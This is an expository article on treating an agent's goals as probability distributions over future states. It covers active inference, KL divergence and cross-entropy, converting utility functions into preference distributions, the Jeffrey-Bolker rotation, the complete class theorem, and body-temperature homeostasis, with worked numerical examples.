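# Representing an agent's goals and preferences as prior distributions over future states

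## Basic concepts for treating goals as probabilities

Researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning sometimes represent an agent's goals as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the future states the agent wants. Planning then means finding actions whose predicted results come close to that distribution. For example, a person who wants tea expects, in a special sense of the word, to be holding a cup. If their hand is empty, they could remove the mismatch either by giving up the expectation or by picking up the cup. The expectation is a goal because they keep it and act to make it true.

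The idea is central to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to make an internal model and the world match. Outside that theory, *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* recommends it for robots because noisy sensors and unfamiliar settings often make it unclear which end states count as success. A distribution can express that uncertainty, which a plain list of acceptable end states cannot do.

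### States, observations and models

A state is how the world is at a given time, for example whether the tea in a lidded mug is hot or cold. An observation is what the agent senses of the state, such as the warmth of the mug's side. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between the temperature of a heat source and the sensation of warmth. The literature calls states "hidden" because agents have access only to their observations.

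A probability distribution gives every possibility a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that before touching a mug of tea, a person thinks there is a 50% chance it is hot and a 50% chance it is cold. This distribution is the person's prior. Suppose also that a mug of hot tea feels warm 80% of the time, and a mug of cold tea feels warm 20% of the time because it may have stood in the sun. The person touches the mug and it feels warm. Under the prior, the chance of "hot and warm" was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of "cold and warm" was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives the posterior, the distribution after the evidence, which is 80% hot and 20% cold. Papers on active inference use an agent's "beliefs" to mean distributions like these, not sentences the agent would agree to.

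The numbers in the example make up a small generative model, a joint probability model of states and observations, p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s). It is called generative because one can run it forwards to produce imaginary data. A model used for planning must also cover the effects of actions. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, illustrate this with a farmer whose model links soil quality now, this year's crop, the choice of fertiliser, soil quality later and next year's crop. The farmer can use it to reason backwards from a crop to the soil, or forwards from fertiliser to a future crop.

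A plan is a sequence of actions, such as reach, grasp, lift. Active inference papers usually call this a "policy". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise a numerical reward, "policy" means a rule that assigns an action to each state. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) uses "plan" for the sequence and "policy" for the rule.

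### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

If planning means bringing predictions close to a goal distribution, we need a definition of "close". The usual definitions are based on surprise, which *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines as the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. The term does not imply a feeling of being startled. With natural logarithms, an outcome with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1054, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3026.

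Entropy is the average surprise of outcomes drawn from a distribution, and so measures how uncertain the distribution is: 0.6931 for a fair coin, zero for a coin with two heads. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when outcomes come from one distribution, q, and another distribution, p, supplies the probabilities:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of this that remains after subtracting the entropy of q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal:

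KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The person's goal distribution p puts 0.9 on "tea" and 0.1 on "no tea". Reaching for the cup is a slightly clumsy plan, and its predicted distribution q puts 0.8 on "tea" and 0.2 on "no tea". The cross-entropy is 0.8 × 0.1054 + 0.2 × 2.3026 = 0.5448. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444. The difference between them, 0.5004, is the entropy of q.

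The two measures can rank plans differently. A plan that was certain to end with tea would score 0.1054 on both. That is better than the clumsy reach by cross-entropy but worse by KL divergence, because the goal distribution gives a probability of 0.1 to ending without tea. Papers differ in which measure they use. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) gives cross-entropy as the measure of agreement between predictions and preferences, whereas *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) uses the KL divergence. The glossary of *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) lists "cross-entropy" as another name for the KL divergence, but the two are different quantities under the definitions above.

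The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping q and p in the example changes it from 0.0444 to 0.0367. If p gives zero probability to an outcome that q allows, KL(q‖p) is infinite, so a goal distribution that gives an outcome zero probability rules out every plan with any chance of producing it. Da Costa and colleagues define the distributions in their models to have strictly positive probabilities, which keeps the divergence finite.

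Variational free energy applies the same kind of measurement to perception. To work out how surprising an observation is, an agent has to add up its probability over every state that might have caused it. The mug has two such states, but a realistic model has far too many. The agent can instead take any trial distribution q over states and compute

F = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(o, s)] = KL(q‖posterior) − log p(o)

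Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise of the observation, and it equals the surprise exactly when q is the posterior. In the mug example, the surprise of feeling warmth is −log 0.5 = 0.6931. A person who kept the 50–50 prior after touching the mug would have a free energy of 0.9163, and moving to 80–20 would lower it to 0.6931. Approximate Bayesian inference works by reducing F in this way. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) also gives an equivalent form of F, complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far q has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well q accounts for the observation.

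Despite its name, variational free energy is linked to the free energy of thermodynamics only by its mathematical form. Gottwald and Braun compare it to squared error, one of several measures of misfit that would have the same minimum. Variational free energy applies to observations already made. To score plans, active inference uses a related quantity, expected free energy, which also gives a plan credit for the information it is expected to provide.

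### Three meanings of "prior"

Researchers use "prior" for three different things. One is the starting belief already described, the 50% probability assigned to hot tea, which should change in response to evidence.

Another is the preference distribution, which gives holding tea a probability of 90%. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* distinguishes it from prediction. An agent predicts what will happen under a plan using a model it has learned, so its predictions change with the plan. The preference distribution represents how things should be whatever the plan, and a designer normally has to specify it in advance because these agents do not in general learn what they should want. Many authors nevertheless describe it in terms of belief. Da Costa and colleagues use the term "optimism bias" to describe how an agent's model assigns higher probability to preferred sensations. *Bayesian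 inferences about the self (and others)* introduces prior beliefs about the outcomes that people "realistically expect (hope)" to reach, and afterwards calls them goals.

The remaining use of a prior is as a fixed belief that evidence may not revise, so that only action can remove a mismatch with the world. Friston and colleagues simulated an extreme case. Their agent's model predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never quite repeats. Nothing in the environment produced such motion, and without action the agent's state would have decayed to zero. The researchers gave the prediction very high precision, which is the inverse of variance, by setting its standard deviation to about 0.0003. The more precise a prior is, the less evidence changes it, so the agent could hardly remove the mismatch by revising its expectation. Instead, it moved along the predicted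 path and kept to it when the researchers pushed it with an outside force. With action switched off, it drifted about its resting point.

Preference distributions and fixed priors overlap, which probably explains much of the confusion between them, but either can occur without the other. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes a pointing task in which the preference distribution moves to a new target as soon as the user has selected the old one. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that temporary goals like this can change, while preferences tied to survival, such as being full rather than starving, are likely hardwired. Conversely, someone who is unshakeably convinced that their tea is poisoned has a fixed prior but does not want it to be true.

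Confusing the senses causes practical problems. If the person at the table mistook the 90% for a forecast, they would have little reason to reach. A planner needs a prediction of each plan's results that is not biased by its preferences, and Millidge and colleagues point out that active inference puts this at some risk by writing value into the generative model itself. They mark the biased distribution with a tilde to distinguish it, and contrast active inference with control as inference, a related method that leaves the model of the environment unbiased. Gottwald and Braun likewise start with two distributions, one for how the world works and one for what the agent desires, which active inference must merge into a single function before it can minimise anything. They found that no principle of Bayesian inference determines how to merge them, and that the published methods behave very differently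 in simple simulations.

Treating a preference distribution as a starting belief, which the agent revises with experience, can have odd results. Sajid and colleagues let simulated agents on a frozen lake update their preferences this way, and some came to prefer holes because they kept falling into them.

Fixed priors also cause difficulty when one prediction has to serve as both current belief and goal. *Active inference and speech motor control* explains this through movement. The prediction of where the tongue should be needs high precision to act as a goal, which means discounting sensory feedback, but it has to follow that feedback to act as a belief about where the tongue is now. Giving more precision to the prediction leaves less for the feedback, so a speaker with a single prediction would have to stop perceiving in order to move, whereas people do monitor their movements and correct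 them midway.

### Belief and utility

The standard account of choice avoids these problems by representing beliefs and values differently. It represents an agent's beliefs with a probability distribution and its values with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If tea is worth 10, going without is worth 0 and the effort of reaching subtracts 1, then reaching with an 80% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, while sitting still has an expected utility of 0.

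Philosophers express the same division as a difference in direction of fit. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* says that beliefs track what is probable and succeed when they adjust to the world, whereas desires track what is valuable and succeed when the world adjusts to them. Reinforcement learning keeps this division through reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues stress that this reward comes from the environment, so each environment has to supply its own signal, while in active inference preferences belong to the agent, which carries them between environments.

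Friston and colleagues proposed removing the second ingredient. They called the focus on expected reward "a slight misdirection" and specified good behaviour by a distribution of desired states. Such an agent brings about the outcomes it finds most plausible, and these outcomes are good because its prior beliefs about outcomes are its "goals or hopes", as *A formal model of interpersonal inference* puts it. The formal change may be small, since the logarithm of a preference distribution can serve as a utility.

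It is disputed whether treating goals as probabilities captures what desire is. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* objects that using a single predictive model both to adjust to the world and to adjust the world erases the distinction between belief and desire, which explanations of behaviour need. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, answer that some predictions, called "first priors", take priority over the rest, and that this priority supplies the motivating force. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, goes further and argues that the distinction is unnecessary. The objection seems right about models like the Lorenz agent, where one set of predictions both describes the motion and drives it. It applies less to models that store predictions and preferences as separate distributions. *Active Inference* (2026) says that such models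 preserve the classical structure, with posteriors over states standing for beliefs and preferences over observations standing for desires.

On the same account, an agent that behaves strangely has mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model, but never a faulty way of deciding, which makes the scheme hard to refute by observing behaviour. Utility theory has the same problem. Gottwald and Braun note that if utility is defined as loosely as a log-probability, it can fit any behaviour. Economists impose consistency axioms to prevent this, and a preference distribution needs some comparable restriction, such as staying the same across tasks.

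The idea has two main origins. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated planning as inferring which actions are probable, given that the agent reaches its goal. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, then connected that approach to the older aim of maximising expected reward. Separately, in 2005, the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a free-energy theory of how the cortex responds to its input. His July 2009 paper with Daunizeau and Kiebel applied the theory to action without using reward, value or utility, and versions in which the agent chooses among whole plans followed from 2013.

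## A utility function rewritten as a distribution over outcomes

A short calculation turns any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a preference distribution. Suppose an agent will end up with one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and gives them utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to the power of each utility produces three positive numbers, and dividing these by their sum, Z, makes them add up to one:

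q(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(x))

Here Z is 11.107 and its logarithm is 2.408.

| Outcome | Utility | exp(u) | q | Surprise, −log q | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.59 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 | 2.03 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 | 3.47 |

Each unit of utility lost adds exactly one unit of surprise, because u(x) = log Z + log q(x). If a plan leads to the outcomes with probabilities p, averaging both sides over p gives

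Σ p(x) u(x) = log Z − H(p, q)

The left side is the plan's expected utility, and H(p, q) is the cross-entropy. For example, a plan with a 50% chance of A, 30% of B and 20% of C has an expected utility of 1.3 and a cross-entropy of 1.108, which add up to log Z, or 2.408. Since log Z is the same for every plan, the plan with the highest expected utility also has the lowest cross-entropy. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) credits this rewriting to *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) and to a later online essay.

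*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) explains the result in terms of codes. An efficient code uses short codewords for common messages and long ones for rare messages, as Morse code does with its single dot for the letter e. The best code for messages drawn from q uses −log₂ q(x) bits for message x, as shown in the last column of the table. (Codes achieve fractional lengths by packing many messages together.) Cross-entropy is then the average length of a description of what happened, using the code designed for q. People usually choose a code to suit the messages, but here the code stays fixed and the agent changes the world to shorten its description. In Wentworth's example, the code has short descriptions for worlds that contain a finished house, so a builder who turns lumber into a house makes the world's description shorter.

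### Matching a distribution and maximising utility

As the tea example showed, an agent that minimises the KL divergence can rank plans differently from one that minimises the cross-entropy. In terms of utility, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = log Z − expected utility − entropy of p

so a KL minimiser in effect maximises the sum of expected utility and entropy.

| Plan | Expected utility | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
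|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 2.000 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 90% A, 10% C | 1.800 | 0.325 | 0.608 | 0.283 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 1.500 | 0.693 | 0.908 | 0.214 |
| A lottery equal to q | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0 |

A utility maximiser picks the option that guarantees A. A KL minimiser prefers the lottery equal to q, even though its expected utility is about 0.42 lower, because q assigns some probability to B and C, and a guaranteed A assigns them none. It even prefers the second plan, which adds a 10% chance of the worst outcome without any compensating benefit. That could be reasonable if q describes a mix the agent wants over many occasions, such as a varied diet, but it is hard to defend if A is recovery from an illness and C is death.

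The even gamble between A and B distinguishes the two kinds of agent. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst prizes, so no utility maximiser can prefer this gamble to both A and B. The KL minimiser does, because the gamble has a divergence of 0.214, compared with 0.408 for A and 1.408 for B.

Work on active inference has used the KL version. *The anatomy of choice*, by Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, starts from a prior belief that action minimises the KL divergence between desired and attainable states, and derives both expected utility and exploration bonuses from it. The formula above suggests why both appear, since its entropy term rewards plans whose outcomes are more uncertain.

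Wentworth notes that the two aims coincide if the agent cannot change the entropy. Thermodynamics may prevent it from doing so, but if not, a modeller can keep the entropy constant in the model by describing the world in more detail. For example, consider the choice between A for certain and a coin toss that gives A on heads and B on tails. Suppose someone tosses the coin in either case, and the outcome includes how it lands. Both plans now have an entropy of 0.693, all from the coin. If the agent does not care how the coin lands, its preference distribution splits each probability in q equally between heads and tails. The divergence is still 0.408 for A but rises to 0.908 for the toss. The KL minimiser now chooses A, and the gap of 0.5 equals the difference in expected utility.

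The preference for gambling therefore arose because the description left out the coin. The same method works for any set of plans if the description includes every chance event that could affect the outcome, those events happen whichever plan the agent chooses, and the preference distribution is uniform over their results.

q also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Splitting B into "B on Monday" and "B on Tuesday", each with a utility of 1, raises B's total share of q from 0.245 to 0.393. A utility maximiser would choose as before, but a KL minimiser would aim for a higher probability of B.

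### The strength of a preference

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change a utility maximiser's choices, but it does change the preference distribution. Doubling utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 changes the distribution from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). Halving the original utilities instead gives (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). Adding a constant to every utility changes neither the choices nor the distribution, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

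A preference distribution therefore specifies how strong the preferences are, which a utility function does not. The number β represents this strength, with q(x) proportional to exp(βu(x)). Wentworth notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for each value of β. Whoever does the conversion has to choose β, because the utility function doesn't determine it.

The choice of β affects how a KL minimiser behaves, because the agent maximises expected utility plus entropy divided by β. With β = 1, it prefers a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C to A for certain. With β = 2, the divergences are 0.218 for the gamble and 0.143 for A, so it chooses A. With β = 5, the target gives A a probability of 0.993, and the agent behaves almost like a utility maximiser. Researchers who simulate agents in grid worlds call weak preferences of this kind "soft" and strong ones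 "hard". Methods that shift a language model's outputs towards higher reward contain a constant with the same role as β.

Rosas and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Da Costa and co-authors on how well active inference agents plan as β grows without limit. It applies when the agent can see the state and knows how its actions change it. The standard version of expected free energy then gives optimal plans one step ahead, but not in general over longer periods. A more elaborate version, which works out how the agent would respond at each future step, gives optimal plans over any finite period.

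### Utilities with no matching distribution

The conversion needs Z to be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities, but it can be infinite when there are infinitely many outcomes. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised the case of an agent that values paperclips, or pleasure minus pain, without limit, so that every outcome has a better one. Description lengths cannot be negative, so it seemed to Kokotajlo that some outcome would have to be the best.

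Wentworth replied that very low utilities are harmless because their exponentials approach zero. If the utility of n paperclips is −n, for example, utility has no lower limit, but the sum of the exponentials, Z, is only about 1.58. The difficulty arises when Z is infinite, which can happen even if utility is bounded, as when every number of paperclips has utility 1.

Wentworth's solution is to drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose utility is one unit per paperclip up to a cap, and the cap rises without limit. The number of bits needed to describe a given number of paperclips goes to infinity, but the difference in bits between two outcomes stays fixed, at about 1.44 bits per paperclip when β = 1, so outcomes can still be compared. Information theory treats continuous quantities similarly, by comparing description lengths at a fixed precision.

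This is enough for a utility maximiser, which needs only differences in utility, but not for an agent meant to match q. A "distribution" whose total is infinite cannot be sampled, and no set of predictions could match it.

### Exchanging belief for desire

So far p has represented what the agent believes and q what it wants. Rosas and colleagues treat the conversion as one case of a wider symmetry, which they call "object duality". Expected utility is a sum of products, Σ p(x) u(x), so p and u can swap roles, after rescaling, if no utility is negative. For example, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 add up to 3, so one can treat 2/3, 1/3 and 0 as the probabilities and 3p as the payoffs. The plan with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 still has an expected utility of 1.3.

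The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation is a partial exchange. It takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who published the underlying theory in 1965 and 1966. For a constant b, the new probabilities and utilities are

p′(x) = (1 + b u(x)) p(x) / N and u′(x) = u(x) / (1 + b u(x))

where N is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to one. As Rosas and colleagues show, a plan with expected utility E now has an expected utility of E / (1 + bE). As long as 1 + b u(x) is positive for every outcome, this rises whenever E rises, so the ranking of plans does not change.

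With b = 1, the utilities of A, B and C become 0.667, 0.5 and 0. Given a choice between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, the original agent prefers the gamble, by 1.2 to 1. The rotated agent thinks the gamble has an 82% chance of giving A, but values A only a third more than B, while the original agent values it twice as much. It also prefers the gamble, by 0.545 to 0.5. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether an agent values A highly or values it moderately and is optimistic about getting it.

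Some readers thought Wentworth's result explained this rotation. Another commenter, AlexMennen, pointed out that the rotation multiplies the agent's beliefs by its utilities, whereas Wentworth builds a distribution from utility alone and leaves the beliefs unchanged.

Choices do limit what an agent can believe. In *Bayesian utility*, Nesov (2009) considers an agent that ranks A above B and B above C, and asks how it would rank the news that the outcome is "A or C" against the news that it is "B or C". If all three outcomes are equally probable, "A or C" must be better, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.5 in the running example. An agent that prefers "B or C" must have other probabilities, such as 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, which give expected utilities of 0.5 for "A or C" and 0.67 for "B or C". Nesov concludes that the prior is part of preference.

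*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two other conditions that can remove the ambiguity completely. One is that utilities are unbounded above and below. In that case, 1 + b u(x) is negative somewhere for every b except zero, so no rotation is possible. The other is that the agent can judge directly that one event is more probable than another.

Jeffrey's theory also gives probabilities to the agent's own actions, and rotation can make those actions seem to be evidence about the world. Demski (2018), in *Probability is real and value is complex*, describes a traveller choosing between a left and a right path without knowing which of two equally probable worlds they are in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). Going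 left has an expected utility of 0.25, compared with −0.25 for going right. Demski plots each event's probability against its probability times utility, and rotates the graph by 30 degrees. If the traveller was at first equally likely to take either path, going left is still better after the rotation, with an expected utility of about 0.97 compared with 0.29. But a traveller who goes left is now about 75% likely to be in Right World, where left leads to the swamp, up from 50% before the rotation.

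Demski accepts that this correlation is weird but thinks it does follow from the axioms. Others see it as a flaw in the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz disagreed.

The main rival theory, by Leonard Savage, does yield a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* observes that Savage's axioms do not imply this assumption. Without it, one can multiply the probability of each state by some positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and predict the same choices. An agent's choices therefore cannot show whether Savage's probabilities are its real beliefs.

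A comment on Demski's post gives an example of this freedom from finance, the "risk-neutral measure". An investor who dislikes risk and uses ordinary probabilities behaves like one who is indifferent to risk and uses adjusted probabilities. Analysts use the adjusted probabilities to price derivatives.

Belief and desire are still distinct despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity is a serious problem for someone whose only evidence is choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. On that view, other evidence can count. For example, a traveller who has studied a map has grounds for a probability that don't depend on how much they want to see the golden city. Work that uses Jeffrey and Bolker's framework can also distinguish belief from desire. *Learning the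 Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents who refine their values as well as their factual beliefs.

### The complete class theorem

Friston goes further and proposes specifying behaviour without utilities. *Active inference and agency* (2012) absorbs rewards and cost functions (utility functions with the sign reversed) into prior beliefs. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) relates this step to the complete class theorem. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) cites Wald (1947) and Brown (1981) for the theorem.

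The theorem concerns decision rules, which specify an action for each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. According to the theorem, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior and loss function, meaning that it minimizes expected loss under them.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and an agent has to choose before learning which of two states the world is in. A bold option gives A in the first state and C in the second. A safe option gives B in both. A poor option gives C in the first and B in the second. The poor option is inadmissible, since the safe one matches it in the second state and beats it in the first. The other two are admissible, and each is best under some priors. The bold option is best if the prior probability of the first state is above 50%, and the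 safe option is best if it is below 50%. If the utility of A were 4 instead of 2, the bold option would be best above 25%. Someone who chooses the bold option may therefore be confident about the first state or value A highly.

The theorem supports Friston, Adams and Montague's claim that different combinations of priors and costs can produce the same decisions, but it does not show that one can do without costs. In the example, the utilities came first and were needed to decide which options were admissible. The version of the theorem in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* also starts from a decision rule and a cost function, then finds a prior to go with them. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* goes on from the theorem to suggest that cost functions can be treated as priors because they are fixed attributes of the agent. That is a reasonable choice of notation, but the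 theorem does not prove it.

In one model in their paper, Friston, Adams and Montague take the behaviour that would minimise costs and write it into the agent's prior beliefs about how one state follows another. The agent expects to behave optimally and acts to confirm that expectation. Its own equations contain no costs, but the modeller needed costs to choose the prior.

The other model does not need a solution in advance. A car with a weak engine has to park partway up a hill, and can only get there by first driving up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent has a prior belief that it will end up parked in the right place and infers how to get there. Even so, the model still contains the information a cost function would carry, in the form of two lists of probabilities, one that specifies the goal and another that sets the penalty for using the controls.

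Friston, Adams and Montague also argue that priors can specify behaviour that cost functions cannot. A value function assigns a number to each state, and an agent that always moves to states of higher value cannot go round in circles. Walking and handwriting both involve circular movements, which a prior over trajectories can describe easily. The argument applies to value functions of the current state but not to utilities for whole trajectories, since the logarithm of any strictly positive prior over trajectories is such a utility. The framework of Rosas and colleagues allows these utilities.

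### Whether the equivalence explains anything

If every utility maximiser also minimises description length, learning that a particular agent does so may tell us nothing about it. One commenter on Wentworth's post, localdeity, called the result true only in "a degenerate sense". In a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, an agent might dislike a random quarter of them and like the rest equally. Reaching a state it likes would give the agent everything it wants, but would narrow the possibilities only from 100 bits to 99.58. The word "optimisation" suggests a much bigger reduction. The formula supports this complaint, since the number of bits saved per unit of utility depends on β, which is arbitrary for a utility maximiser.

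Wentworth instead values the rewriting because it turns a utility function into a model of the world, which has a meaning beyond ranking outcomes. This might provide better foundations for a theory of agents, but that hope depends on future theorems that do not follow from the equivalence alone.

Friston, Adams and Montague argue that theories based on reward are empty because they explain behaviour as maximising value, then define value as whatever behaviour maximises. They say their own theory avoids this circularity because it explains how slower processes, such as learning and natural selection, set the priors for faster ones. But natural selection can equally well explain why animals find food rewarding, so a theory of reward could avoid the circularity in the same way.

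*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the complete class theorem to conclude that any network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference. A description that fits every network in the class cannot explain why two of them behave differently. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) tries to make this generality useful. If many reinforcement learning algorithms can be rewritten in the same form, all the differences between them appear as differences in their models of the world, which researchers can then compare. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* also defends the wider theory as a mathematical tool, and compares it to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conservation laws. Rosas and colleagues do not favor either active inference or standard reinforcement learning, and they treat claims about how living things actually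 work as separate from the mathematics.

These replies are fair, but the rewriting still predicts no behaviour that utility theory did not already predict. KL matching is easier to test because it implies that an agent will sometimes prefer a gamble to getting any one of its prizes for certain. Researchers could look for such choices once they had fixed the list of outcomes and the strength of the preference.

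## Keeping body temperature constant with a prior that does not update

A healthy person's core temperature stays close to 37 °C on hot and cold days. Physiologists call this kind of stability homeostasis. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, describe how cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, modelled it on the thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and compares it with the set point, a reference value chosen by the user. Any difference produces an error signal that starts a correction.

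In active inference, as Gottwald and Braun explain, a preference distribution replaces the set point, so the body "expects" to be at 37 °C. Suppose someone falls into a cold lake and their internal temperature sensors read 35 °C. An ordinary expectation would move towards that reading, but this one stays at 37 °C, so the mismatch lasts until the body warms up, which requires action such as shivering or finding dry clothes. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook with the same title, quotes the textbook on the many levels this control can involve, including sweating and the distribution of air conditioning across a society.

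The target can change. Sennesh and colleagues (2022) note that many recent models use fixed preferences, which correspond to homeostatic set points or ranges, but that early versions of active inference specified whole trajectories, which correspond to set points that change over time. Physiologists call this allostasis. During a fever, for example, the target rises for a few days, so a person at 37 °C shivers. In *simulating interoceptive inference*, Seth describes work led by Alec Tschantz and Giovanni Pezzulo that uses active inference to simulate homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control of the body.

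### How precision turns an expectation into a set point

The cold swimmer's case is easy to calculate if both the prior and the errors in the reading follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The posterior mean is then an average of the expected temperature and the reading, weighted by their precisions. If the reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, its precision is 1/0.5², or 4. For a prior with standard deviation σ, the estimate is

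m = (37/σ² + 35 × 4) / (1/σ² + 4)

| Standard deviation of prior | Precision of prior | Estimated temperature | Pressure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35.40 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 36.98 | 7.9 |

The last column shows the pressure to act, the rate at which free energy falls as action raises the reading. It equals the gap between estimate and reading, multiplied by the reading's precision. With the loosest prior, perception lowers the swimmer's estimate by 1.6 degrees, which removes most of the mismatch. With the tightest, it lowers the estimate by only 0.02 degrees, so the pressure to act is about five times as strong.

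Even a very precise prior shifts as evidence accumulates, because in ordinary Bayesian learning each posterior becomes the prior for the next reading. After 100 independent readings of 35 °C, the mean of even the tightest prior in the table would fall to 36 °C. After 1,000, which takes less than twenty minutes at one reading a second, it would be about 35.2 °C. A body that worked this way would come to treat hypothermia as normal. To keep its set point, it must start every update from 37 °C, however many low readings came before.

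### Separating the present from the future

A tight prior makes the agent misjudge its own temperature. The swimmer's body is probably close to 35 °C, but the agent estimates 36.98 °C and is overconfident, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.05 °C. This error doesn't harm a reflex like shivering, which in these models responds to the gap between the predicted and actual readings, but it can ruin a plan.

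Suppose the swimmer has reached the shore and can either rest in the open, which would leave their temperature unchanged, or get into a sleeping bag, which would raise it by 1.2 degrees within an hour. Their preference distribution for their temperature at the end of that hour has a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and their predictions have the same standard deviation. The KL divergence of each prediction from the preference distribution is then twice the square of the difference in means.

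| Estimate of present temperature | Divergence if resting | Divergence with sleeping bag |
|---|---|---|
| 35.40 | 5.12 | 0.32 |
| 36.98 | 0.0008 | 2.8 |

Someone with the more accurate estimate gets into the sleeping bag, while someone whose estimate comes from the tight prior stays in the cold because they think they are already warm and that the bag would give them a fever.

Later models avoid this by using one distribution to estimate the present and another to represent the desired future. *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (2019) keeps the two separate in its calculation. It multiplies a state estimate, which summarises past observations and controls, by a second term. The result is a distribution over possible actions, and the agent takes the most probable one.

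With this arrangement, the preference distribution keeps the target fixed at 37 °C an hour from now, while the swimmer uses the evidence to update their estimate of their current temperature to about 35 °C.

### How a few bodily priors could produce many goals

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, about how a fixed prior for body temperature might be connected to actions it does not explain by itself, such as packing a jacket. Kulveit starts from a gap in the theory. A system that only reduced prediction error would make its surroundings more predictable and explore enough to learn where its sensations came from, but nothing would drive it to do what evolution favours. The usual solution is to add fixed priors.

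Kulveit guesses that evolution produced these priors by reusing older machinery. Animals without large brains already had control systems, some working through chemicals in the blood, that kept important variables within range. When a general-purpose predictive brain evolved, it could receive signals about the inside of the body from these systems, so genes did not have to specify every useful state of the world for a network that had yet to learn about it. Kulveit thinks DNA has too little room to specify a career, but probably enough to make an animal seek food and mates, protect its body and perhaps, in a social species, try to gain status.

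A learned belief about habits can become something like a goal. In Kulveit's example, a person learns that they typically wear a sweater or jacket when it is 10 °C outside. Before going out, they strongly believe that they will soon be wearing something warm, so they predict that they will pick it up on the way.

Kulveit describes the step from goal to action as conditioning on a future state, and a small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a person has so far taken a jacket on half of all cold days, and stayed warm on 95% of the days with a jacket and 10% of the days without one. If they assume nothing about whether they will be warm today, the probability of taking a jacket is 50%. If they assume that they will be warm, it rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. The evidence about jackets is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the fixed prior on warmth.

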